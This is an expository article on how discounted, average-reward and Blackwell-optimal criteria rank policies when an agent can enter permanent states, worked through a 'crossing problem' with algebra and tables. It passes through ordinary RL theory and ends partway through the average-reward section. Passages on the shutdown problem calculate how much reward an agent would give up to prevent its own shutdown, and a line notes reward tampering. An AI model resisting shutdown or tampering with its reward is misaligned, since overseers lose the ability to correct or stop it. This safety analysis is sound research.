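# Discounted, average-reward and Blackwell-optimal objectives for long-lived agents

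## Describing the environment: rewards, permanent states and moves that cannot be undone

In reinforcement learning and dynamic programming, an *agent* is a decision-maker that acts step after step in an environment and receives a number, the *reward*, after each act. Many agents have no natural stopping point. A program that restocks a warehouse or balances a power grid runs for as long as its owners leave it on, so its rewards form an endless stream. To compare ways of behaving, the designer needs a *criterion*, a rule that ranks them by the reward streams they produce. Several criteria are in common use, and on many problems they rank the same behaviour highest. They can rank different behaviours highest when an agent can give up reward now and enter a state that it can never leave.

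### States, actions and policies

The standard model of an environment is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of the states the environment can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and the rewards. The process is called Markov because the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) describes a person who, say once a day, observes which of finitely many states a system is in and chooses one of finitely many actions. The person then receives an income, and the system moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action.

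A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Policies can also choose actions at random or use the whole history, but this rarely helps in a finite MDP. In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, Yu and Heidt (2026) work mostly with fixed policies that don't randomize, because these include an optimal policy for each of the expected-reward criteria they study.

The work that led to the 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* included an early commercial use of the model, a catalogue-mailing problem at the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company (Howard, 2002). The model had about 50 states, with a transition each season, and the reward was the marginal profit from a transition minus the cost of the catalogues mailed. The best policy balanced immediate return against the effect on future transitions, rather than maximizing immediate return alone.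 The predicted improvement was a few percent, worth several million dollars a year.

### Four ways to rank an endless stream

Total reward fails as a criterion for most endless reward streams. An agent that earns 1 per step forever and one that earns 2 both have an infinite total, so their totals can't be used to rank them. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) treats such totals as non-existent and rules out comparing them.

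Total reward does work as an objective for tasks that end. The classical way to model an ending is to use an *absorbing state*, which the agent cannot leave once it has entered, and set every later reward to 0. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) explains that, in practice, the agent then jumps back to a start state and begins another episode. If the absorbing state instead keeps giving rewards, the task has not ended and the total is infinite again.

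Four criteria can stand in for the total:

- *Geometric discounting* multiplies a reward's weight by a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay, and ranks policies by the weighted total.
- *Average reward* ranks policies by their *gain*, the expected long-run average reward per step from a given starting state.
- *Blackwell optimality* selects the policies that are optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1.
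- *Transition-dependent discounting* lets the discount factor vary with the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it enters.

The first three date from around 1960. Bellman had studied discounted totals by 1957. Howard's 1960 book examined the average reward, which stays finite when the undiscounted total does not. Blackwell addressed the same difficulty in 1962 by treating the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted ones. In 1969 Veinott introduced a graded family of criteria. The lowest is average reward. The next also counts *bias*, the total reward a policy collects above or below its long-run average before it settles into its long-run pattern. The highest coincides with Blackwell optimality.

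Reinforcement learning mostly adopted discounting, though Mahadevan (1996) argued in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* that average reward suits cyclical tasks better. Work on variable discounts was more scattered until White's paper unified it by making the discount a function of the whole transition. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives a similar discount from seven axioms about rational choice. This discount depends on state and action, and can exceed 1 in places as long as discounting prevails in the long run.

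### The crossing problem

These criteria can disagree even in a small decision problem. In the *crossing problem*, the agent starts in state W, where it has two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in W. "Cross" begins a one-way passage of n steps, each with reward 0, the last of which brings the agent into state H. H is absorbing and gives a reward of 2 per step forever.

When n = 10, an agent that always stays collects 1 at every step, while an agent that crosses at once collects 0 for ten steps and 2 at every step after that. After 15 steps the first agent has 15 and the second has 10. Both have 20 after 20 steps, and after 1,000 steps the first has 1,000 and the second has 1,980. Both totals grow without limit, so comparing them over an infinite future does not rank the agents, and comparing them after a fixed number of steps gives a ranking that depends on the number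 chosen.

To cross, the agent gives up its usual reward of 1 per step for n steps, then receives an extra 1 per step forever. Each criterion sets a different limit, or none, on how large n can be before crossing is no longer worthwhile. Later sections change one feature at a time, such as the length of the passage or the reward in H, so that any change in the result has only one possible cause.

The agent can no longer turn back once it chooses "cross", n steps before it reaches H, because the passage has no exit. The reward of 2 is only what the reward function assigns, and H may be a state that the designers never wanted. In that case, the agent gets a high reward from a commitment it cannot undo, an outcome called *lock-in*.

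### Working out what kind of environment it is

Whether an agent can undo a bad move depends on the environment, whichever criterion the designer picks, and can mostly be determined by drawing a graph. The graph has a dot for each state and an arrow from one dot to another whenever some action makes that move possible. Exact probabilities and rewards do not matter at this stage. The next step is to find the *closed sets*, which are groups of states that no arrow leads out of. An absorbing state is a closed set containing only one state.

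Consider a robot in a building with three rooms, A, B and C. It can stay where it is for no reward, or move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Each full lap gives a total reward of 3, an average of 1 per step. The robot can get from any room to any other under some policy, so the process is *communicating*.

Now suppose the robot starts in a packing crate. Any first action moves it to room A, and it can never return to the crate. The four-state process is no longer communicating, but losing access to the crate can't matter later, since every policy leaves it for good. This process is *weakly communicating*, meaning that every state that can matter in the long run stays reachable, so the robot can always recover from a mistake. Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, credit the communicating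 class to Bather in 1973 and the weakly communicating class to Platzman in 1977.

Suppose we remove the crate and dig a pit outside room C, with an action that drives the robot in and none that gets it out. The reward in the pit is 0. A policy of doing laps now has two closed regions, the rooms and the pit, so the process is *multichain*. The starting state determines which region the robot ends up in, and the best gain is 1 from any room and 0 from the pit. Yu and Heidt note that in multichain processes, a policy may irrevocably commit the process to a worse long-run regime.

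A drawing with more than a handful of states is easy to misread. Wan and colleagues describe an equivalent test, which is to see where the process goes under a policy that gives every available action some positive probability.

1. If it keeps returning to every state, the process is communicating.
2. If it settles into a single closed region and abandons some states, ask whether *every* policy would abandon those states. If so, the process is weakly communicating.
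3. If some policy could linger for ever in the abandoned states, or if the process can end up in more than one closed region, it is not weakly communicating. Then work out the best gain from each starting state and see whether it varies.

Efficient algorithms exist for the first two steps, and Bather's decomposition carries the search on, level by level, through environments that fail them.

The crossing problem is multichain in the strict sense and not weakly communicating, because not every policy leaves W. Under the policy "stay", the agent remains in W for ever, so W and H are two separate closed regions. It is easy to misapply the test here by considering only policies that sometimes stay and sometimes cross. Under those policies the agent eventually crosses, so H is the only closed region, just as the robot with the crate had only its rooms.

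Yet the best gain from W is 2, the same as from H and from every point along the passage. An agent that has stayed in W for a thousand steps can still cross, so judged by long-run average alone, it cannot make an irreparable mistake. The worst it can do is never cross. If we change the reward in H to 0.5 and keep the transitions the same, the best gain becomes 1 from W and 0.5 from H, and crossing becomes a mistake that the agent can never repair. The transitions therefore determine which moves are irreversible, but whether an irreversible move lowers the best achievable gain also depends on the rewards.

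| Environment | Smallest closed set | Best gain, by starting state | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms | {A, B, C} | 1 everywhere | Communicating |
| Rooms and crate | {A, B, C} | 1 everywhere | Weakly communicating |
| Rooms and pit | {pit} | 1 from a room, 0 from the pit | Multichain |
| Crossing problem, H pays 2 | {H} | 2 everywhere | Multichain in the strict sense only |
| Crossing problem, H pays 0.5 | {H} | 1 from W, 0.5 from the passage or H | Multichain |

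Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish two uses of "multichain". The strict use requires that at least one policy produce two or more closed regions, while the loose use covers any MDP. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) adopts the loose use and treats "multichain" and "general" as synonyms. The strict use includes harmless cases, even the three rooms, because a robot that always stays put has three closed regions, one for each room. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) gives a three-state example in which adding one action, staying put in one state, changes the class. From here on, "multichain" without a qualifier means that some policy can settle into more than one closed region *and* that the best gain depends on the starting state, which is the case in which an agent can do itself permanent harm.

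The opposite of the strict term is *unichain*, which describes processes in which every policy leads to a single closed region. Much of the theory of average reward assumes this property, which is a strong assumption. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) characterises unichain environments without randomness as those in which every two loops share a state. Joining two unichain environments by a door in each direction generally produces one that is not unichain, even though the agent can still get everywhere. Tsitsiklis proved in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* that deciding whether a process fails to be unichain is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every large model. For anyone assessing a real environment, it is more useful and easier to check whether the agent can get back.

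### Two meanings of "ergodic"

Papers on safety often ask whether an environment is *ergodic*, and the word has two meanings that are easy to run together.

In one sense, ergodicity concerns which states stay reachable. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if any state can be reached from any other under some suitable policy, so that the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. This is close to "communicating" above. Other authors use the same name for a stronger condition. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) quotes a textbook definition that requires *every* deterministic policy to produce a single closed region. The three rooms fail this condition because the robot may choose to stay put. Readers who see "we assume ergodicity" should therefore check which definition the author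 is using. The pit and the crossing problem are non-ergodic under both.

The other meaning, *reward ergodicity*, is that one endless run earns the same average as many parallel runs. In an example from Baumann and colleagues where this fails, a delivery robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 for each time step on the way. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where the robot has a 1% chance per trip of meeting someone who destroys it. The safe route takes 20 steps. Averaged over many robots making one trip each, the direct route earns about 89 points and the safe route 80. But a single robot that always goes direct has only about a 37% chance of surviving its first 100 trips (0.99 to the power of 100), and over an endless run it is almost certain to be destroyed.

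The delivery robot's problem is non-ergodic in both senses, which may be why people confuse them, but neither kind of non-ergodicity implies the other. The crossing problem is non-ergodic in the first sense because H has no exit, but it contains no randomness, so a thousand agents following one policy from W earn the same on average as one agent. A betting game in the same paper is non-ergodic only in the second sense. Each round, a fair coin toss either adds 50% to the player's fortune or takes away 40%. Later wins can recover any loss, and the average fortune over many players grows by 5% a round, but nearly every individual player's fortune shrinks towards zero.

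In the first sense, real environments are mostly non-ergodic, most often because things break. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them reasonably well. A helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot recover on its own, and a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift is stuck there. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts such environments with Atari video games, long a standard test for learning agents. An agent that loses at Atari restarts the same game, so it has little reason to be careful, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff may never get to use what it learned.

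Software agents can take irreversible actions even though they have no body. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleting records, submitting forms, sending messages and committing payments among the actions whose effects persist whatever the agent does next. In a task with many steps, taking such an action early also leaves the agent fewer corrections it can make later.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives a good reason to be more wary of assuming ergodicity than of making other simplifying assumptions. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the real noise has another distribution, but one designed for an ergodic environment may fail catastrophically in a real environment, because the ergodicity assumption rules out catastrophes.

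A yes-or-no classification of reversibility is too coarse for some purposes. Any helicopter has a tiny chance of meeting a fatal gust, so Moldovan and Abbeel require only that the agent be able to return home with at least a probability the user sets in advance. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) makes the severity and extent of irreversible states an adjustable quantity from 0 to 1 in eight robot-manipulation settings. According to the paper, earlier frameworks for robots that learn without a human to reset them either assumed a reversible MDP or acknowledged irreversible states but offered no way to measure their effect.

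## Geometric discounting: working out what an agent will pay to enter a permanent state

Geometric discounting is the most common criterion in reinforcement learning. It ranks policies by the expected value of their *discounted return*, the weighted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ is the discount factor and r₀ the present reward. The sum stays finite as long as the rewards are bounded. A reward of 1 per step for ever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

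Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish two reasons for using γ. Sometimes discounting is part of the problem, because money loses value or a machine may fail. Otherwise the designer adds γ to keep the sum of rewards finite or to make learning easier, and nothing in the environment dictates its value. The choice still matters because it defines which policy the agent is optimizing for, as Schneckenreither (2020) points out in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*.

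### The break-even rule

In the crossing problem, let r be the reward per step for staying in W, c the reward per step in the passage and R the reward per step in H, with c below r and r below R. An agent that always stays has a return of r/(1 − γ). An agent that crosses at once gets c for n steps and R for ever after, which gives

c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿR/(1 − γ).

Crossing is better when this is more than r/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − γ) and collecting the terms in γⁿ gives the break-even rule:

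γⁿ > (r − c)/(R − c).

The left side, γⁿ, is the share of the total weight that falls after the passage, because the weights from step n onwards add up to γⁿ/(1 − γ) and all the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). With r = 1, c = 0 and R = 2, the right side is ½, so the agent crosses if more than half of the weight falls after the passage.

The agent therefore crosses a 10-step passage only if γ is above 0.933, and a 100-step passage only if γ is above 0.9931. An agent with γ = 0.99 accepts at most 68 steps without reward. Staying is worth 100, while crossing is worth 100.98 at 68 steps and 99.97 at 69. An agent with γ = 0.999 accepts up to 692 steps. If each step in the passage gives a reward of −1 instead of 0, the right side rises to ⅔ and the agent with γ = 0.99 accepts at most 40 steps.

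The total weight, 1/(1 − γ), is also called the *effective horizon* because it roughly measures how many steps ahead the agent looks. Rewards beyond that horizon still count. When γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, but 37% of the weight lies beyond step 100, and it takes 459 steps to cover 99% of the total weight.

| γ | Effective horizon | Longest passage if H pays 2 | If H pays 10 | If H pays 100 |
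|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 21 | 43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 68 | 229 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 692 | 2,301 | 4,602 |

A tenfold increase in the effective horizon makes the longest acceptable passage about ten times as long. A tenfold increase in the reward in H, from 10 to 100, only doubles that length, because the length grows with the logarithm of the reward. The discount factor therefore affects the length much more than the reward does. Still, a large enough reward will make the agent cross a passage of any fixed length, which matters if the agent might tamper with its own reward signal and the reward has no upper limit.

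### Discounting as a chance of dying

γ can also be read as the probability that the run continues after each step, whatever the agent does. The expected total reward before the run ends, with no discounting, then equals the discounted return. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, offer this as a philosophical justification for geometric discounting, in which the agent may die at any step and does not care what happens afterwards.

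On this reading, the effective horizon is the agent's expected lifetime, and γⁿ is its chance of surviving the passage. With the standard rewards, the agent crosses if it is more likely than not to reach H alive. With a 1% risk of death per step, it crosses if the passage takes at most 68 steps, because its chance of survival falls just below 50% at 69.

This is the right way to plan if the risk is real and constant, but if the designer chose γ for convenience, the agent is planning for a risk that does not exist. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a constant γ may also be inaccurate when the chance of ending depends on the state or the action, which calls for discounts that vary by state.

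The reading also assumes that the agent knows the risk exactly. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) recounts Sozou's 1998 result for an agent that doesn't. If the agent's death rate, or *hazard*, is constant but unknown, and its possible values follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1 + kt). This is the *hyperbolic* discount that psychologists often use to describe people. It drops quickly at first and slowly later, because an agent that has survived for a long time probably had a low hazard all along.

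### Crossing now or never

So far the agent has had only two options, crossing at once and never crossing. It could also stay for a while and cross later. If it waits k steps first, its return is

(1 − γᵏ) × (return from always staying) + γᵏ × (return from crossing at once).

This is a weighted average of the two returns, so it can never exceed the larger one. A geometric agent therefore crosses either immediately or never, unless the two returns are equal, in which case every delay is equally good.

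Waiting does not change the agent's choice either, because after a thousand steps in W it faces the same problem with the same weights. In terms of survival, *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that only a constant hazard gives a *memoryless* survival curve, in which the chance of surviving the next stretch does not depend on how long the agent has already survived.

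This is an example of *time consistency*. A discount is time-consistent if the action an agent now plans for a later situation is always the one it would choose on reaching it. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a discount is time-consistent exactly when the weights the agent uses at any later time are proportional to the ones it used at the start. Geometric weights meet this condition because each step forward multiplies all the remaining weights by the same number, 1/γ. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had already shown that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent kind if the weight depends only on how far away a reward is.

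Other forms of discounting can make an agent put off crossing forever. Take a passage of 10 steps and an agent that weights the t-th reward from now by 1/(t(t + 1)), a formula that Dewanto and Gallagher list among the alternatives to geometric discounting. These weights add up to 1, so always staying is worth 1. Crossing at once is worth only 0.18, but the best plan, staying for 23 steps and then crossing, is worth 1.017. The agent therefore stays. At the next step it repeats the calculation and finds that the best plan is still to cross in 23 steps, so it never crosses.

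The problem goes away if the weights depend on the agent's age, so that the t-th reward of its life always has weight 1/(t(t + 1)). The weights it uses at different times are then proportional, so it stays for 23 steps and crosses as planned. A consistent agent can therefore have a good reason to wait, but only if the way it discounts future rewards changes as it gets older.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which inconsistency leaves an agent with no reward. The agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows with waiting, from ½ to ⅔ to ¾ and so on towards 1. If the agent looks only two steps ahead and weights both steps equally, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects. An agent that discounts geometrically stops waiting after finitely many steps, whatever its γ. With γ = 0.9, it takes ¾ at the third step.

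Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested the theory in a simulation. Their agent could take a reward of 4 at any step or work through six steps for a reward of 1,000. It knew the environment but planned by sampling possible futures. With γ at 0.4 or below, it always took the small reward and collected 792 over 200 steps. At 0.6 or above, it always pursued the large one and collected 33,000. By their measure, it never departed from the plan it had made one step earlier, at any γ they tried. At 0.5 it wavered between the two policies, which Lamont and colleagues attributed to the policies being too close in value for the planner to separate reliably. However, an exact calculation makes the patient policy worth at least about twice as much at 0.5, so the wavering was probably due more to the planner's sampling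 error than to similar values. Nothing in this environment was permanent, so an agent that started on the wrong path could change course.

Consistency also requires γ to stay fixed. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies agents whose discount factor changes from step to step and shows that they can abandon their earlier plans. In the crossing problem with n = 10, an agent with γ = 0.9 stays in W. If its operators raise γ to 0.99, perhaps to make it plan further ahead in another task, it leaves at once, and lowering γ again will not bring it back.

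None of this shows that a rational agent ought to use geometric discounting. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) points out that economists adopted it because it was tractable, and that Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. Time consistency guarantees that the agent will carry out its plan, but not that its value of γ was sensible.

### Misjudging another agent's discount

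Anyone who knows an agent's γ can use the break-even rule to predict which permanent state the agent will head for. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the predictor assumes the wrong kind of discounting.

In this setting, a program helps a person reach a goal, for instance by reminding a patient why physical therapy is worth doing. The goal is an absorbing state with a reward of 1. Other absorbing states, the *distractors*, are closer to the person but have smaller rewards. At each step the program can either do nothing or intervene, which makes the person more far-sighted for that step. The person discounts hyperbolically, with weights 1/(1 + kt), but the program plans as if the discount were geometric. If the goal is d steps further away than a distractor with reward r,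 a geometric discounter heads for the goal when γᵈ > r. This is the break-even rule with c = 0 and R = 1.

A program that overestimates the person's patience will fail to intervene when the person needs help, so it should err toward a lower γ. The standard choice is the *mean hazard rate*, which replaces the uncertain hazard with its average and gives γ = exp(−k). Moore and colleagues prove that with this choice the program never misses a necessary intervention. They also prove the same guarantee for γ = 1/(1 + k), which is always higher and so leads to fewer unnecessary interventions.

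If k = 1, a distractor worth 0.4 is one step away and the goal is two steps away, the person values the goal at ½ and the distractor at 0.4, and so will reach the goal without help. A program that uses γ = 1/(1 + k) = 0.5 predicts this correctly, but one that uses exp(−1), about 0.37, predicts that the person will choose the distractor and intervenes unnecessarily.

The proofs assume that moves have certain outcomes, that the steps along the way carry no penalty and that the person never acts at random. Moore and colleagues relaxed the last two assumptions in simulations of 1,000 randomly generated processes, each with 8 to 20 states and run five times. Moves still had certain outcomes in the main runs, but the program had to learn the transitions. Programs that used γ = 1/(1 + k) did better than programs that modelled the person's discount as hyperbolic, even though it really was hyperbolic.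 The hyperbolic programs predicted the person's valuations more accurately, but their mistakes led them to miss more of the necessary interventions. When given the true transitions, the hyperbolic programs did as well as a program that knew everything.

These experiments used only simulated people. The model also left out preference reversals, where someone prefers the distant goal in advance but gives in when the distractor is close, and such reversals are a large part of the case for hyperbolic models. The results are therefore weak evidence about real patients. The proofs are more useful because they show that it matters whether an error overestimates or underestimates patience. Moore and colleagues' program should underestimate it, since the danger is that the person never reaches a distant good state. Someone worried that an agent will make a long journey to a *bad* permanent state should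 overestimate the agent's patience.

### What impatience prevents and what it allows

An impatient agent misses good permanent states. If the passage is 100 steps long, an agent with γ = 0.99 stays in W for ever, because doing so maximizes its discounted reward. After 10,000 steps it has collected a total reward of 10,000, while an agent that crossed at the start has collected 19,800, and the gap grows by 1 with every further step.

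If H is a state that the designers never wanted, the same impatience protects them by limiting how much reward the agent will give up to get there. Similarly, Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate its shutdown button.

Suppose a geometric agent with discount factor γ receives a reward of 1 per step, and its operators will shut it down after 100 steps, ending its rewards. Preventing the shutdown would gain it γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ) in present value, so that is the most reward it would give up now to do so. This is about 0.0003 when γ = 0.9, 37 when γ = 0.99 and 905 when γ = 0.999.

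Patience is part of what makes an agent useful, as *The Shutdown Problem* acknowledges, so building impatient agents has a drawback. An agent with no patience at all would always take the largest reward available at the next step. Researchers also dispute how much such theorems show about catastrophic risk. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for existential risk needs substantial further assumptions, for instance about what else the agent values, since a catastrophe would frustrate many of the goals it might have. The calculation above gives only how much reward the agent would give up if it cared about nothing except its own reward.

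Impatience is also an unreliable protection, because it only limits how much reward an agent will give up, and the agent can enter some bad permanent states by giving up very little. If the passage is one step long, the agent will cross for any γ above 0.5.

Worse, an impatient agent will give up a good future for a small immediate gain. Change the crossing problem so that H is only one step away and pays 0.5 per step, half of what the agent gets in W, but the step into H gives a one-off bonus of B. Entering H is now a permanent loss. The agent still enters if

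B + 0.5γ/(1 − γ) > 1/(1 − γ), which means B > (1 − 0.5γ)/(1 − γ).

The agent takes the bonus only if it exceeds 500.5 when γ = 0.999, 50.5 when γ = 0.99, and 5.5 when γ = 0.9.

### Repeated small risks

In that example the agent could see exactly what it was giving up, but an irreversible loss is more often a small risk that comes with a convenient option. On every trip, the delivery robot from the first section can take the direct route, which takes 10 steps, averages about 89 points and carries a 1% risk of destruction, or the safe route, which takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. Baumann and colleagues leave open how discounting relates to this kind of problem, but for this robot we can work it out with a few lines of algebra.

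Count each trip's reward at its start, and let D be the discounted return from always taking the direct route. The robot gets 89 now. With probability 0.99 it survives and faces the same situation 10 steps later, so

D = 89 + 0.99γ¹⁰D, which gives D = 89/(1 − 0.99γ¹⁰).

The safe route always brings the robot back, but after 20 steps, so its return is

S = 80/(1 − γ²⁰).

Write x for γ¹⁰. The direct route is better when 89(1 − x²) > 80(1 − 0.99x), which rearranges to

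89x² − 79.2x − 9 < 0.

This holds for every x from 0 up to about 0.9918. The tenth root of 0.9918 is about 0.9992, so the robot chooses the deadly route for any γ below about 0.9992. Counting the rewards at the end of each trip instead barely changes this threshold.

| γ | Return from the direct route | Return from the safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 850 | 439 |
| 0.999 | 4,482 | 4,038 |
| 0.9999 | 8,099 | 40,038 |

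An effective horizon of 1,000 steps is too short to reflect the safe route's long-run advantage, even though the robot's trips take only 10 or 20 steps. Without discounting, a robot that always goes direct can expect to earn 8,900 points before someone destroys it. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip, after 2,240 steps, and keeps earning.

The direct route is attractive partly because it is faster. It earns 8.9 points per step and the safe route earns 4, a much wider relative gap than 89 to 80. If both routes took 20 steps, but their average earnings stayed at 89 and 80 points and the direct route's risk stayed at 1%, the robot would choose the direct route only for γ below about 0.9958. It would therefore still choose the direct route at γ = 0.99.

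Reading γ as the chance of surviving each step explains why the robot is so careless. The crowd destroys it on 1% of direct trips, or about 0.1% of steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot plans as if it had a 1% chance of dying at every step on either route, ten times the real danger on the direct one. It therefore assumes a 9.6% chance of dying during any ten steps, whichever route it takes, and gains little by avoiding the further 1% risk from the crowd.

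## Average reward: what changes when only the long run counts

Average reward ranks policies by their gain alone. It has no discount factor, so a designer doesn't have to choose a horizon or assume a risk of termination that the agent doesn't face. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, developed learning algorithms for long-lived agents with this objective and called it under-studied. The main drawback of average reward is that no finite stretch of rewards, however long or bad, can change the ranking.

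### Gain and bias

The *gain* of a policy from a state s is the limit of its expected average reward:

g(s) = lim (1/N) × E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_N−1] as N grows.

For a fixed policy in a finite MDP, this limit always exists. If the policy can end up in any of several closed regions, its gain is the average of their long-run rewards per step, weighted by the probability of ending up in each. So when a one-time gamble determines which region the agent stays in forever, the gain depends only on the gamble's mean long-run reward per step.

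In the crossing problem, staying has a gain of 1 from W. Crossing has a gain of 2 however long the passage is, because the shortfall from the n steps without reward, divided by N, goes to zero as N grows.

*Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) defines *bias* as the expected sum, over all steps, of the reward minus the gain. An agent that crosses a 10-step passage receives 2 less than its gain at each step of the crossing and exactly its gain afterwards, so its bias from W is −20. An agent that always stays has a bias of 0. If the running total of these differences never settles, the bias is its long-run average. For example, rewards that alternate between 0 and 2, starting with 0, have a gain of 1, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0 and the bias is −½.

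The total reward after N steps is about N times the gain, plus the bias. For the agent that crosses, this gives 2,000 − 20 = 1,980 after 1,000 steps, the total given in the first section.

### Where to end up, then how to behave there

In a communicating process the best gain is the same from every state, and a single equation determines it. A multichain process needs two. Zurek and Chen explain that the agent has to steer towards the best closed region it can reach and also perform well once it is inside. Writing g for the best gain and h for a bias-like quantity, the *gain equation* is

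g(s) = max over all actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′),

and the *bias equation* is

g(s) + h(s) = max over the remaining actions a of [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′)].

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and the remaining actions are those that attain the maximum in the gain equation.

The gain equation contains no rewards. It compares actions only by where they lead, and eliminates every action that lowers the best gain the agent can still expect. The bias equation then compares the remaining actions by their immediate reward and the bias of the next state. Wang and Atia (2026) explain this order in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. With t steps left, a difference in gain changes the total reward by t times its size, while differences in immediate reward and bias stay bounded, so the difference in gain outweighs them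 when t is large enough.

We solve the crossing problem starting from H, where the agent has no choice. The bias equation there is g(H) + h(H) = 2 + h(H), so g(H) = 2. Only differences in h matter, so we can set h(H) = 0. Each state in the passage leads to the next and also has gain 2. By the bias equation, h is then 2 lower for each step further from H, so a state j steps from H has h = −2j.

In W, the gain equation is g(W) = max{g(W), 2}, which holds for any g(W) of 2 or more. If g(W) were above 2, only staying would attain the maximum, and the bias equation would require g(W) = 1, a contradiction. So g(W) = 2 and both actions survive. The bias equation becomes

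2 + h(W) = max{1 + h(W), −2(n − 1)}.

Staying can't attain the maximum, since that would mean 2 = 1, so the agent must cross, and h(W) = −2n. The length of the passage affects the bias but not the decision.

The gain equation matters more when the permanent state is a bad one. In the version from the last section where H is one step away and pays 0.5 a step, entering H earns a one-off bonus of B. Entering could satisfy the gain equation only if g(W) were 0.5, and the bias equation rules that out because staying already earns 1 a step. So g(W) = 1, and the gain equation eliminates entering before the bonus is considered. An agent with γ = 0.99 enters if B exceeds 50.5, but an average-reward agent stays however large B is.

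Zurek and Chen warn that simplifying the system by letting the bias equation range over all actions may produce solutions with the wrong gain. In the bonus example, g(W) = 5 and h(W) = B − 5 would satisfy both equations, although no policy earns more than 1 per step in the long run.

The gain equation also lets us define an irreparable mistake precisely. Zurek and Chen call an action *gain-dropping* if it lowers the best gain the agent can expect from then on. Every such action may move the agent to a state from which no policy is certain to bring it back. In the crossing problem, no action is gain-dropping when the reward at H is 2, but crossing is gain-dropping when the reward is 0.5.

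### No limit on the price

With average reward, the break-even rule of the last section reduces to R > r. The agent crosses if H gives more reward per step than W, no matter how long the passage is or how large the penalty is for each step in it.

Suppose the reward in H is 1.001 per step and the passage lasts a million steps. Crossing has a gain of 1.001 and staying a gain of 1, so the agent crosses. It gives up a million units of reward while crossing and recovers them at 0.001 per step, which takes a billion steps in H. At one step per second, the passage takes under 12 days and the recovery almost 32 years. A geometric agent would make the same choice only if its effective horizon were at least about a billion steps.

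Neither an added penalty of 1,000 on every step of the passage nor a one-off loss of a trillion at the door would change the decision. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the difference to the definitions, since gain depends only on the infinitely long tail of the rewards, while discounted value combines early and late rewards and gives the early ones much more weight.

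An average-reward agent would also give up any finite amount of reward to reach H if H is a state that the designers never wanted. In the last section's shutdown example, an agent with γ = 0.99 would give up at most 37 units of reward to prevent a shutdown 100 steps away. For an average-reward agent, the shutdown reduces the gain from 1 to 0, so the agent would give up any finite amount to prevent it, even if the shutdown were a billion steps away. An unwanted permanent state that yields slightly more reward per step than ordinary operation is therefore a more serious problem under this criterion than under discounting, where the agent may not pursue the state if reaching it takes many steps or sacrifices a lot of reward.

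### Now, later, but not never

Gain also does not depend on any finite delay. A plan to stay for k steps and then cross has a gain of 2 whether k is 0 or a trillion, and only a plan never to cross has a gain of 1. Every finite delay is therefore equally good for an average-reward agent, whereas a geometric agent crosses at once or never. A method that maximises only gain may settle on any finite delay. The bias equation breaks the tie in favour of crossing at once, and Blackwell optimality extends this idea.

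Delay also leaves the gain unchanged when the policy is random. If the agent crosses with probability p at each step, its gain is 2 for every p above 0 and 1 when p is exactly 0. When p is one in a million, the agent waits about a million steps on average before crossing, but its gain is still 2. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) warns that such jumps can make gradient-based methods inefficient, because these methods improve a policy through small changes, any of which can alter the gain drastically.

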